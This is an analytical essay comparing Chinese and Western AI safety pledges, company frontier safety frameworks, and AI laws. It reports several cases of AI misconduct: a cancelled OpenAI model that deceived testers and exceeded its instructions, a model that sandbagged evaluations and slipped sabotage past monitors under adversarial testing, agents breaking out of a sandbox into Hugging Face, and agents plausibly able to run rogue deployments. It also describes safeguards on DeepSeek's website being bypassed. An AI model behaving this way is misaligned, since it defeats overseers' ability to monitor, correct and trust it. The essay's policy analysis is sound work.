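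The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, announced the AIIA commitments in December 2024. The ministry also guides the industry alliance that led the effort. The first seventeen signatories were Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, China Mobile, China Telecom's AI company, DeepSeek, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Megvii, MiniMax, SenseTime, Tencent, Volcano Engine, Z.ai, 01.AI and the security firm 360. Moonshot and StepFun are not on the list. Volcano Engine is ByteDance's cloud business, so there is some doubt about whether the commitments also bind the ByteDance team that trains the models.

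The signatories of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) make six commitments. The table lists them in English translation beside the Seoul clauses.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training (I) | Test rigorously before each release or update (II) |
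| Thresholds | Set levels at which severe risk would be intolerable (II) | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" (I) |
| Safeguards | Explain how risks will stay within the thresholds (III) | Set out processes for finding and reducing risks (I) |
| Halting | Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below the thresholds (IV) | None |
| Improvement | Keep improving methods (V) | A general promise in the introduction |
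| Staff | Assign people and resources (VI) | Appoint a responsible leader and specialist teams (I) |
| Disclosure | Publish a framework by a fixed date and report on carrying it out (VII) | Disclose safety measures, abilities, limits and risks, with no date (V) |
| Outsiders | Explain how, if at all, they take part in assessments (VIII) | Accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" (introduction) |
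| Data and infrastructure | Less detailed | Two full commitments (III and IV) |
| Open-source models | No specific line | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" (I) |

Singer concluded that the Seoul commitments probably inspired the Chinese text directly, because the two are so similar and share some identical language. The largest difference is in the row on halting. A "baseline" could work like a threshold, but the AIIA signatories did not agree on what a company must do when a model crosses it. The word "realistic" also lets a company choose a baseline that its next model can meet.

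Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when China's government wanted to show that it was embracing AI. This seems plausible because the commitments came out a few years after a crackdown on technology companies that had hurt confidence in the industry.

The AIIA wording on testing is firmer in one respect, since the signatories promise to test before every release or update, without the qualifier "as appropriate". But the tests they mention cover reasoning, decision-making and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. A company could keep this promise by checking that its model gives sound medical advice, without testing whether it can help someone make a weapon. Loss of control comes up only in the last commitment, on research, where the signatories agree to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

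The commitments include long passages on data and infrastructure partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A pledge on AI *anquan* naturally covers poisoned training data and stolen customer records as well as dangerous models.

There has been little follow-up. The text sets no deadline or penalty and names no body to check whether companies comply. China Daily noted that the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, highlighted the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies, the same number as at the start.

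CAICT does run tests that could serve as follow-up. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes CAICT's invitation to Chinese companies to register for its first assessments of the year. The invitation suggests that registration is voluntary, in which case a company can skip a test it expects to fail. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT, evaluated coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. This shows that state-linked testers are willing to publish an unflattering result for the industry.

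Concordia AI also monitors the companies. In August 2026 it reported that several models had crossed a key threshold on its risk-monitoring platform and that its risk indices had risen severalfold. But an outside organisation chose these thresholds, and no company has agreed to stop at them.

ByteDance is an example of how hard it is to attribute a company's actions to the pledge. Concordia AI noted in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department, and the AIIA signatories had promised to set up specialist safety teams. But the pledge was 22 months old by then, and ByteDance had plenty of other reasons to want such a department.

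### Whether the dialogues led to the pledges

The IDAIS meetings and the company pledges involve some of the same people. Zhipu's Zhang Peng signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, two months before his company joined the Seoul commitments. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, met the scientists in Beijing, and his company joined the commitments later.

Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the AIIA signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025, seven months after the AIIA commitments came out, so their signatures can't have led to the commitments but might influence a later revision.

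A rough check is whether companies with an IDAIS signatory on staff joined the pledges more often than the others. The table covers eight leading Chinese developers, including 01.AI, which was still a leading developer in 2024.

| Company | Staff signed an IDAIS statement by 2025 | Joined Seoul | Among the first AIIA signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ByteDance | Yes | No | Yes, through Volcano Engine |
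| StepFun | Yes | No | No |
| 01.AI | No, but its founder met the scientists | Yes | Yes |
| MiniMax | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | No | No | Yes |
| Moonshot | No | No | No |

One of the three companies with an IDAIS signatory joined the Seoul commitments, compared with two of the five without one. Two of the three joined the AIIA commitments, compared with four of the five. Eight companies are far too few for statistics, and StepFun's co-founder signed an IDAIS statement only after both pledges had come out, but these figures don't suggest that contact with the scientists made a company more likely to join. An approach from a ministry-backed alliance would better explain the AIIA signatures, since it would also account for DeepSeek and Alibaba.

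Zhipu is the strongest case for thinking that the scientists' statements influenced a company. Zhang signed the red lines two months before Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, which suggests a connection, and the red lines would have prepared him for a promise about intolerable risks. But the organisers of the Seoul commitments were approaching Chinese companies at about the same time, and fifteen other companies accepted the same text although none of their staff had signed an IDAIS statement by then. Zhang may simply have taken the subject seriously and agreed to both. An account from inside Zhipu of why it accepted when its rivals did not would help to settle this.

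None of the five Beijing red lines appears in the AIIA commitments, and the Seoul signatories let each company choose its own thresholds. Judging by the wording, the AIIA borrowed from Seoul, and there is no sign that it borrowed from IDAIS.

The scientists may have had more effect on Chinese policy circles than on companies. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to trace the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest conclude that international forums and publications helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China. Their main examples are the 2023 British summit and the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, both of which involved senior Chinese scientists.

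The association gave a bigger platform to Andrew Yao, an IDAIS convener, and to Fu Ying, who signed in Shanghai. CAICT is also a member, so the association is a plausible way for a scientists' meeting to influence the people who write pledges for Chinese industry. But it was launched two months after the AIIA commitments and imposes no requirements on developers. Singer and colleagues also suspect that the government backs it mainly because China wants a role in global discussions.

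### What downloadable weights do to a promise about release

Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have all published the weights of leading models. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can still filter requests, ban a customer, fix a safeguard that someone has bypassed, or withdraw the model after release. Once people have downloaded the weights, a company can't do any of this for their copies.

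Z.ai added request screening and monitoring to GLM-5.3, but these work only where somebody runs them. It also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. That training is part of the weights, but users can weaken it with further training. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modify or use the model. Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted by the China Media Project, considers open-source models "particularly hard to safeguard against misuse".

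Publishing a model's weights changes how a company should apply clause IV of the Seoul commitments, which concerns the risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose users send a model 1,000 requests for help with an attack and a filter stops 990 of them. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the remaining risk comes from the other ten requests. If the users can run the model themselves without the filter, the risk comes from all 1,000. A developer that plans to publish its weights should therefore compare its threshold with the risk of the model without safeguards.

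For such a developer, a limit on release is close to the capability limit that the Beijing signatories wanted. The developer can still train a dangerous model and keep it private, but if it publishes everything it trains, it can keep a dangerous ability from the public only by not building it.

Even a test without safeguards may understate the danger. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another group with enough computing power, data and skill could in principle have made similar gains. Few criminals could manage that today, though a government probably could. A careful developer would have to estimate how dangerous skilled outsiders could make its model over the following year or so.

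A delay still has some value, because defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers get it. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high severity, in software such as the Linux kernel. Two weeks seems short for this, because maintainers have to write each repair and users then have to install the new version.

Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from openness, not barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). The argument has some merit. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on American models had made them decline to help. Public weights also let outsiders test a model without the developer's permission. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, published its own assessment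 of GLM-5.2 and found it significantly weaker than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that could not have leaked into the training data. By contrast, the British parliamentarians who wanted to know who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro had to wait for Google to tell them.

But a company that waits can still publish its weights later, and it can't take them back once they are out. A developer surprised by how fast a dangerous skill has grown, as Z.ai was, has good reason to wait until it understands the model.

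The AIIA signatories promised "appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects, which the Seoul signatories did not specifically address. The promise is vague, but Z.ai's staged release is a reasonable example of what it could mean, though accounts of the release don't connect it to the pledge.

### How much the pledges are worth

On the hopeful view, companies on both sides of the US-China rivalry have now accepted similar language. Singer calculated that most companies making powerful generative AI had signed at least one of the two texts. A customer, journalist or foreign official can therefore ask both DeepSeek and OpenAI how they tested a model before release, what they found, and who is responsible for its safety.

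Researchers at the China Media Project got past the safeguards on DeepSeek's website in about five minutes, although the company said it had dealt with the problem. The British institute had needed up to seven hours to get past the safeguards of some of the models it tested. The two groups used different methods, so the difference in times proves little by itself. But DeepSeek has promised rigorous testing before every release, so it would be fair to ask what that testing showed.

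A more sceptical view is that the companies give up very little by making the pledges, because Chinese firms answer mainly to the state. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) found that ten of the seventeen signatories had input into national AI standards. A body involved in the drafting helped write sample test questions in which advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power. A company could truthfully report a large safety effort that consists mostly of political censorship.

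If the state sets the limits, the companies' own promises on catastrophic risks may add little until the state cares about those risks. The think tank that tested coding models ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from Beijing's inaction that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

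Official views seem to be changing. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that a framework from China's most influential AI standards body showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. By September 2026, Concordia AI was reporting that China's AI regulator had raised loss of control and biological risks.

The commitments could still have value, even though the sceptics are right about why the companies signed them. In 2019 and 2020 the same industry alliance produced recommendations and a "self-discipline" pledge, and Singer traces China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to them. A voluntary text backed by a ministry may have a better chance of becoming law than one signed by American companies in Seoul.

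The AIIA commitments include no promise to halt, which matters more if Chinese regulators build on them as they stand. Regulators would have a basis for requiring tests, safety teams and disclosure, but nothing in the text would stop a company from releasing a model that failed its tests. Z.ai and MiniMax would then be the only Chinese companies still training large models under a promise to withhold dangerous ones, and neither has published the level of danger at which it would withhold a model.

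## Whether red lines have shaped training and release decisions

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on a model because of its hacking ability and released it four weeks later. In September it cancelled the launch of the next version, which had deceived its testers. Z.ai held back a model's weights for two weeks. In November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Each decision concerned something on the Beijing list, but no public evidence shows that a red-line statement influenced any of them. The companies' own rules had more effect, at least at OpenAI.

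| Decision | Rule that applied | Cost to the company | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows, then releases, GPT-6 Astra | Critical threshold for hacking | Some weeks, plus computing power for monitoring | Its framework required stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | No published threshold | A launch planned for October | Deception and exceeding instructions |
| Z.ai delays GLM-5.3's weights | None published | Two weeks | Hacking ability |
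| Anthropic declares its research threshold met and carries on | Threshold for automated research | Extra security and monitoring, but no required halt | Expected acceleration |

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards only before release at the lower High threshold, but at Critical the company must also reduce the risks sufficiently during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and suggests that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking.

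Further tests showed that Astra did meet the threshold, and OpenAI released it on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the safeguards the company had added by then. Staff encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated it more strictly and monitored everything it did, including its written reasoning. New models also had to pass an alignment test before employees could use them.

The decision clearly burdened OpenAI. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", partly because the company stopped training new models for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI also monitors Astra whenever customers let it use tools, which takes a lot of computing power.

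But the rule was OpenAI's own. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of the framework dates to 2023, so the Critical level for hacking probably predates the Beijing statement of March 2024.

Anthropic's Mythos models had hacking abilities similar to those of OpenAI's models, but Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for hacking. In mid-August, Anthropic argued in a report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Days later, OpenAI, which does have a written rule, announced that it was pausing some model work. This difference is some evidence that the rule mattered.

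This is weak evidence, though, because OpenAI also had the worse accident. Its agents had broken out of a closed test environment, whereas Anthropic's models had got into outside systems after staff mistakenly gave them internet access. Both companies were also preparing to go public, and the White House was working on a process for evaluating models before release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, hours after the Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company held the model back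 because it showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back.

No threshold in OpenAI's published framework required this, because the framework treated deception only as a subject for study. Jain's "bar" may have been the alignment test that OpenAI introduced with Astra. If so, the company did more than it had publicly promised.

It is harder to judge how much OpenAI gave up by not launching GPT-6.1. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, and Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The decision also has a good commercial explanation. Businesses don't want an agent with access to their files and email to lie or exceed its instructions, so GPT-6.1 would have been a bad product even if nobody at OpenAI had worried about catastrophe.

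The Beijing line on deception would have led to a different result. It forbids building a system that *can* consistently mislead its designers about how dangerous it is. OpenAI caught GPT-6.1, so it probably did not cross the line. GPT-6 Astra came closer because, when OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it deliberately did badly on evaluations without being detected and sometimes got sabotage past the monitors.

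OpenAI points out that these were adversarial tests and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. That is reassuring about the model's behavior, but the Beijing red line limits what a system is able to do. OpenAI withheld a model that actually deceived its testers but released one that could hide its abilities when instructed to.

### A delay without a framework

Z.ai had no published safety framework when it delayed GLM-5.3's weights in August, so no rule of its own required the delay. The delay is still the most promising case for the scientists' influence. Z.ai's leaders had signed IDAIS statements, and the company delayed a model with strong hacking skills and let defenders use it first, as the London signatories had asked developers to do four months earlier.

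But Z.ai is not known to have cited the declaration. Its rival OpenAI had announced its own delay a week before, and leading American companies were already giving selected partners early access. Copying them would explain Z.ai's decision at least as well as the declaration would. Z.ai also gave up little by waiting, since it published everything after two weeks.

xAI's framework was late rather than missing. To delay Grok 4, the company would have had to treat its own draft thresholds as binding.

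### Can AI already improve itself without "approval and assistance"?

The Beijing line against systems that can improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance" has two readings. On the strict reading, a system crosses the line if it can improve itself without one of the two, even if it still needs the other. On the loose reading, it crosses the line only if it needs neither.

| Situation | Strict reading | Loose reading |
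|---|---|---|
| A researcher sets each task, checks the result and corrects it | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| A researcher sets a goal, and agents improve the next model for a week without help | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Agents improve the next model without anyone's knowledge | Crossed | Crossed |

The strict reading seems better. If approval alone were enough, the signatories would have had no reason to add "and assistance". The loose reading would also let a company automate all of its research once an executive approved the plan, and a company that wants faster research has an incentive to approve it.

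OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Researchers had assigned the tasks, so the agents had human approval for this work but no assistance with it. On the strict reading, they would have crossed the line if a few hours' research counted as improving themselves.

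Building a better model takes a long chain of such tasks. Suppose a project has ten in a row, and agents have a 46 per cent chance of succeeding at each, regardless of how the others went. Working alone, they would finish all ten about once in 2,400 attempts. If they could try each task five times and recognise a success, they would finish about 62 per cent of projects. That figure is too high, because an agent that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. But the calculation still suggests that people help a lot just by telling good results from bad ones, even if they write none of the code.

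Agents are also taking over some of the checking. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, compared with 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

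On Anthropic's own index of model ability, models improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so research without clear answers may have sped up less.

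In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates what doubling the pace of progress would mean for researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In Anthropic's example, the yearly gain would rise from ninefold to 81-fold. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which is three normal years of progress in one.

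Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, which rises to about ten because good ideas become harder to find as research goes on. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

These are rough figures from a simple model, but if they are even close, each researcher now supervises far more work than one person can follow. People can approve a goal and look at the result, but they can't explicitly approve most of the steps in between. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors it "may lose visibility across certain processes".

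Agents may also act without human approval. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. This finding is relevant mainly to the self-replication half of the Beijing line. Agents did act without approval in the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI did not learn of it for a week.

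On the strict reading, AI systems have crossed the line for short pieces of research but probably not for building a whole new model. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not seem close to replacing all of its research scientists and engineers. On the loose reading, there is no good evidence that any system has crossed the line. The signatories did not choose between these readings, so a company can choose the one that suits it.

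### What followed when Anthropic met its threshold

Anthropic's threshold concerns whether AI could replace the company's researchers or has doubled the pace of progress, so Anthropic could meet it even if a person had approved every step.

The company announced on 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the first is a forecast about the company's research and the second is about a single model.

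Allowing forecasts makes the threshold more useful, because by the time test scores show that progress has doubled, the research behind it is months old. Anthropic admitted in a filing on 2 November that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version called it plausible that the speedup had exceeded a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

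Anthropic's policy then calls for five things:

- ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers
- complete records of important AI development work, which AI would search for threats from staff or from other AI systems
- systematic tests of its models' alignment
- internal testers who find more ways around its safeguards than outside bounty hunters do
- published reports on all of this, with outside review

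Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed one of its goals, on internal testing, on 6 October, almost three months early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company has also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date.

None of these measures requires Anthropic to stop. Its policy requires a delay in only two cases, and both depend on its rivals. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead, which is unlikely when the leading American companies are only a few months apart. The second is when all its competitors have shown that they have contained the risk, and then Anthropic must delay only while its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

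Anthropic postponed its November training run to work on security and alignment. The policy calls for strengthening both at this threshold, so the threshold may have contributed to the delay, but Anthropic could have followed the policy without postponing the run.

Outside reviewers have no veto either. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's earlier argument that the risk from automated research was very low. METR judged that the original version of Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Under the Venice proposal, states could have let independent experts block further training after such a finding. Anthropic's policy instead has the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether the case is good enough. If their main justification for going ahead is that rivals are creating the same risk anyway, the board and the company's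 Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve.

### How the companies revised their promises to halt

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have made their limits depend more on what competitors do. OpenAI did so first, in April 2025. AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that a new clause lets the company adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

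OpenAI did not cite this clause in its safety overview for Astra, even though at least one rival had already released a model with similar hacking abilities. So the clause hasn't obviously weakened OpenAI's decisions yet. But it gives OpenAI an excuse, and every developer can point to a less careful rival.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the standard itself. It describes the requirements for safeguards at the High level as very vague and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. This vagueness matters more than the clause on rivals, because a company that decides for itself when it has "sufficiently" reduced a risk hardly needs an exception. OpenAI's leaders can also reject the recommendations of its internal safety advisers, although a board committee oversees their decisions.

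Anthropic made the larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It argued that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

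This prisoner's dilemma is real, but Anthropic gave up the promise before anyone had tested it, and acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous, and asks whether the company broke its promises. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. The essay also concedes that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

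The defence is right about the text, but it makes the original promise worth much less. A limit that a company may drop when rivals ignore it isn't a red line in the scientists' sense, and it offers little protection in a race, when people most need it.

Later changes were smaller and did not all weaken the policy. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in cases its rules did not cover. In July it narrowed the research threshold, so that AI's contribution would not count if overall progress was steady or slowing. It said it wanted to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it had found difficult to define. Anthropic declared the new version met four months later, which weighs against the suspicion that it moved the threshold to avoid reaching it.

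### Do the companies cite the scientists?

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy doesn't mention IDAIS, the Global Call or even the Seoul commitments, although its list of changes goes back to 2023. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra cites only the company's own framework. These are only two documents, and a longer technical report or another company's framework could cite the statements. But they cover the Beijing statement's subjects of hacking, weapons, deception and self-improvement, and a company would be expected to explain its reasons in them.

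Companies do name laws. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. A company has to show regulators that it complies with their rules, but it gains little by crediting a group of scientists, even one whose ideas it has used.

Some of Anthropic's ideas resemble the scientists' proposals. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument for the safety of their most capable systems, and that third parties decide whether the argument is adequate. The Venice signatories asked for much the same thing in 2024, but their proposal built on company policies like Anthropic's.

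The timing of company policies doesn't show whether the statements influenced them either. Anthropic added its first threshold for automated research in October 2024, seven months after the Beijing statement, explaining that the ability to automate research could lead to advances too fast for it to evaluate. The Beijing signatories may have helped draw its attention to the subject, but researchers at Anthropic could see the same danger in their own work.

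### Decisions that leave no public trace

Outsiders learn mostly about models that companies announce. OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 only after a newspaper reported it, and companies may have cancelled other models without outsiders finding out. If the Beijing statement persuaded an executive not to start training a system that could copy itself, the only trace might be an email or a conversation.

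Companies also withhold their reasons. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the acceleration of its research, saying it could help other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, but METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models, so readers cannot check those behind the November announcement.

People inside Anthropic know more. The company promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and its board and trust also receive them. These people could say whether anyone mentioned a red-line statement when the company decided whether to delay a training run.

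Statements and company policies can also have the same cause. By early 2026, AI systems were finding serious flaws in widely used software, which would have been enough to alarm the London signatories in April and OpenAI's safety staff in August, even if neither group had read the other's writing. Anthropic and OpenAI define their self-improvement thresholds by how fast research moves and whether AI could do the researchers' jobs. If their frameworks instead required "explicit human approval and assistance" before a model improved itself, the phrase would almost certainly have come from the Beijing statement.

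## How governments turn the limits into duties

In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI models, but it still has to obey the law behind the code. A government can bind a company that never signed anything, either by passing a law or by attaching conditions to public money or market access. It can also negotiate a pledge, which commits only the companies that join, though refusing a government is harder than ignoring an open letter.

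### How scientists' limits on genetic engineering became rules

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different sources. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about inserting genes from tumour viruses. The following February, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with graded precautions, which required more secure laboratories for experiments that looked riskier. They also ruled out a few experiments.

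The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American biology, set up an advisory committee at the request of Berg's group. In June 1976 the NIH published guidelines that built on the Asilomar recommendations. Scientists who took NIH money had to follow them or risk losing it. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the necessary approval.

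The guidelines did not bind private companies that took no federal money. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to close this gap, but none passed. Companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly followed the guidelines anyway. From 1980, the NIH ran a voluntary scheme that let companies submit projects for review without giving away trade secrets.

The threat of a law gave companies a strong reason to comply, since an accident at one that had ignored the guidelines would probably have revived the bills. Some cities acted without waiting for Congress, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, which passed an ordinance in 1977 that applied the guidelines to everyone doing such work there. An injured worker could also have used the guidelines in court as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Compliance became easier from 1978, when the NIH began relaxing the rules as researchers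 learned that most of the experiments were safer than they had feared. Companies might have been less cooperative if the rules had stayed strict while the market grew.

AI developers face some of the same pressures, but not the funding condition that made the NIH guidelines binding. Frontier developers pay for training mostly with private capital, so a government has no grant to withdraw. Berg and his colleagues also worked in the field they wanted to restrain, while most IDAIS signatories don't train frontier models. Market access is a closer equivalent to a grant, and the Beijing signatories proposed using it as leverage. Governments can also refuse to buy a company's products, but the Pentagon used this kind of pressure in early 2026 to punish Anthropic for keeping its limits.

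### What the laws require

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 calculations in training | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
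| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 calculations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report serious incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar to California's, but report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Due on 1 January 2027 |
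| China's interim measures on generative AI | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Pass a security assessment and register before launch if the service could sway public opinion | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension, and fines under other laws | 15 August 2023 |

The European and American triggers depend on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. A common estimate is six calculations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model that uses 200 billion parameters at a time and trains on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion calculations, or 1.8 × 10^25. That is above the EU's threshold but well below California's.

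Training compute is easy to measure, but a threshold based on it can miss capable models. DeepSeek's V3, which rivalled leading models when it came out in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same estimate, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, a third of the EU's threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as risky enough to fall under the rules, which partly solves the problem in Europe.

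The penalties differ even more than the triggers. Suppose a company with revenue of $50 billion could earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model early without the tests it had promised. If regulators caught half of all such violations, the fine would have to exceed $200 million to make cheating unprofitable. The EU could fine this company up to $1.5 billion. California could fine it only up to $1 million per violation, so it would have to count more than 200 violations to exceed $200 million. California's law will therefore have to work mainly through embarrassment and the company's fear of breaking the law.

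### The European Union

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned certain uses of AI outright, such as social scoring and manipulating people into serious harm. These bans are true red lines, but none of them matches a red line in the Beijing statement.

For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act instead requires developers to manage risk. The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Others must show this another way.

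OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developer, but a Chinese company that offers a large enough model in Europe has the same legal duties as OpenAI.

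Under the safety chapter, a company decides in advance how much risk it would accept and goes ahead only if it judges that a model stays within that limit. If the risk is too high, the company must reduce the risk, hold the model back or withdraw the model. Before release, it sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable. This report is probably the nearest thing in law to the safety case that the IDAIS signatories in Venice wanted.

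The company still makes the first judgement, as it does under the Seoul commitments. But the Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on the model, and require the company to restrict or recall it. The power to fine is only a few months old, so it is too early to tell how hard officials will press a company that disagrees with them.

The Act mostly covers models that companies put on the market. A developer that planned to release a model in Europe would have duties during training, but one that trained a dangerous model only for its own research might not. The Beijing red lines on capability would apply to both developers.

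The EU reached some of its limits before the scientists met in Beijing. Member states approved the text of the Act in early February 2024, a month earlier, and an explanatory passage in it mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, along with weapons and hacking.

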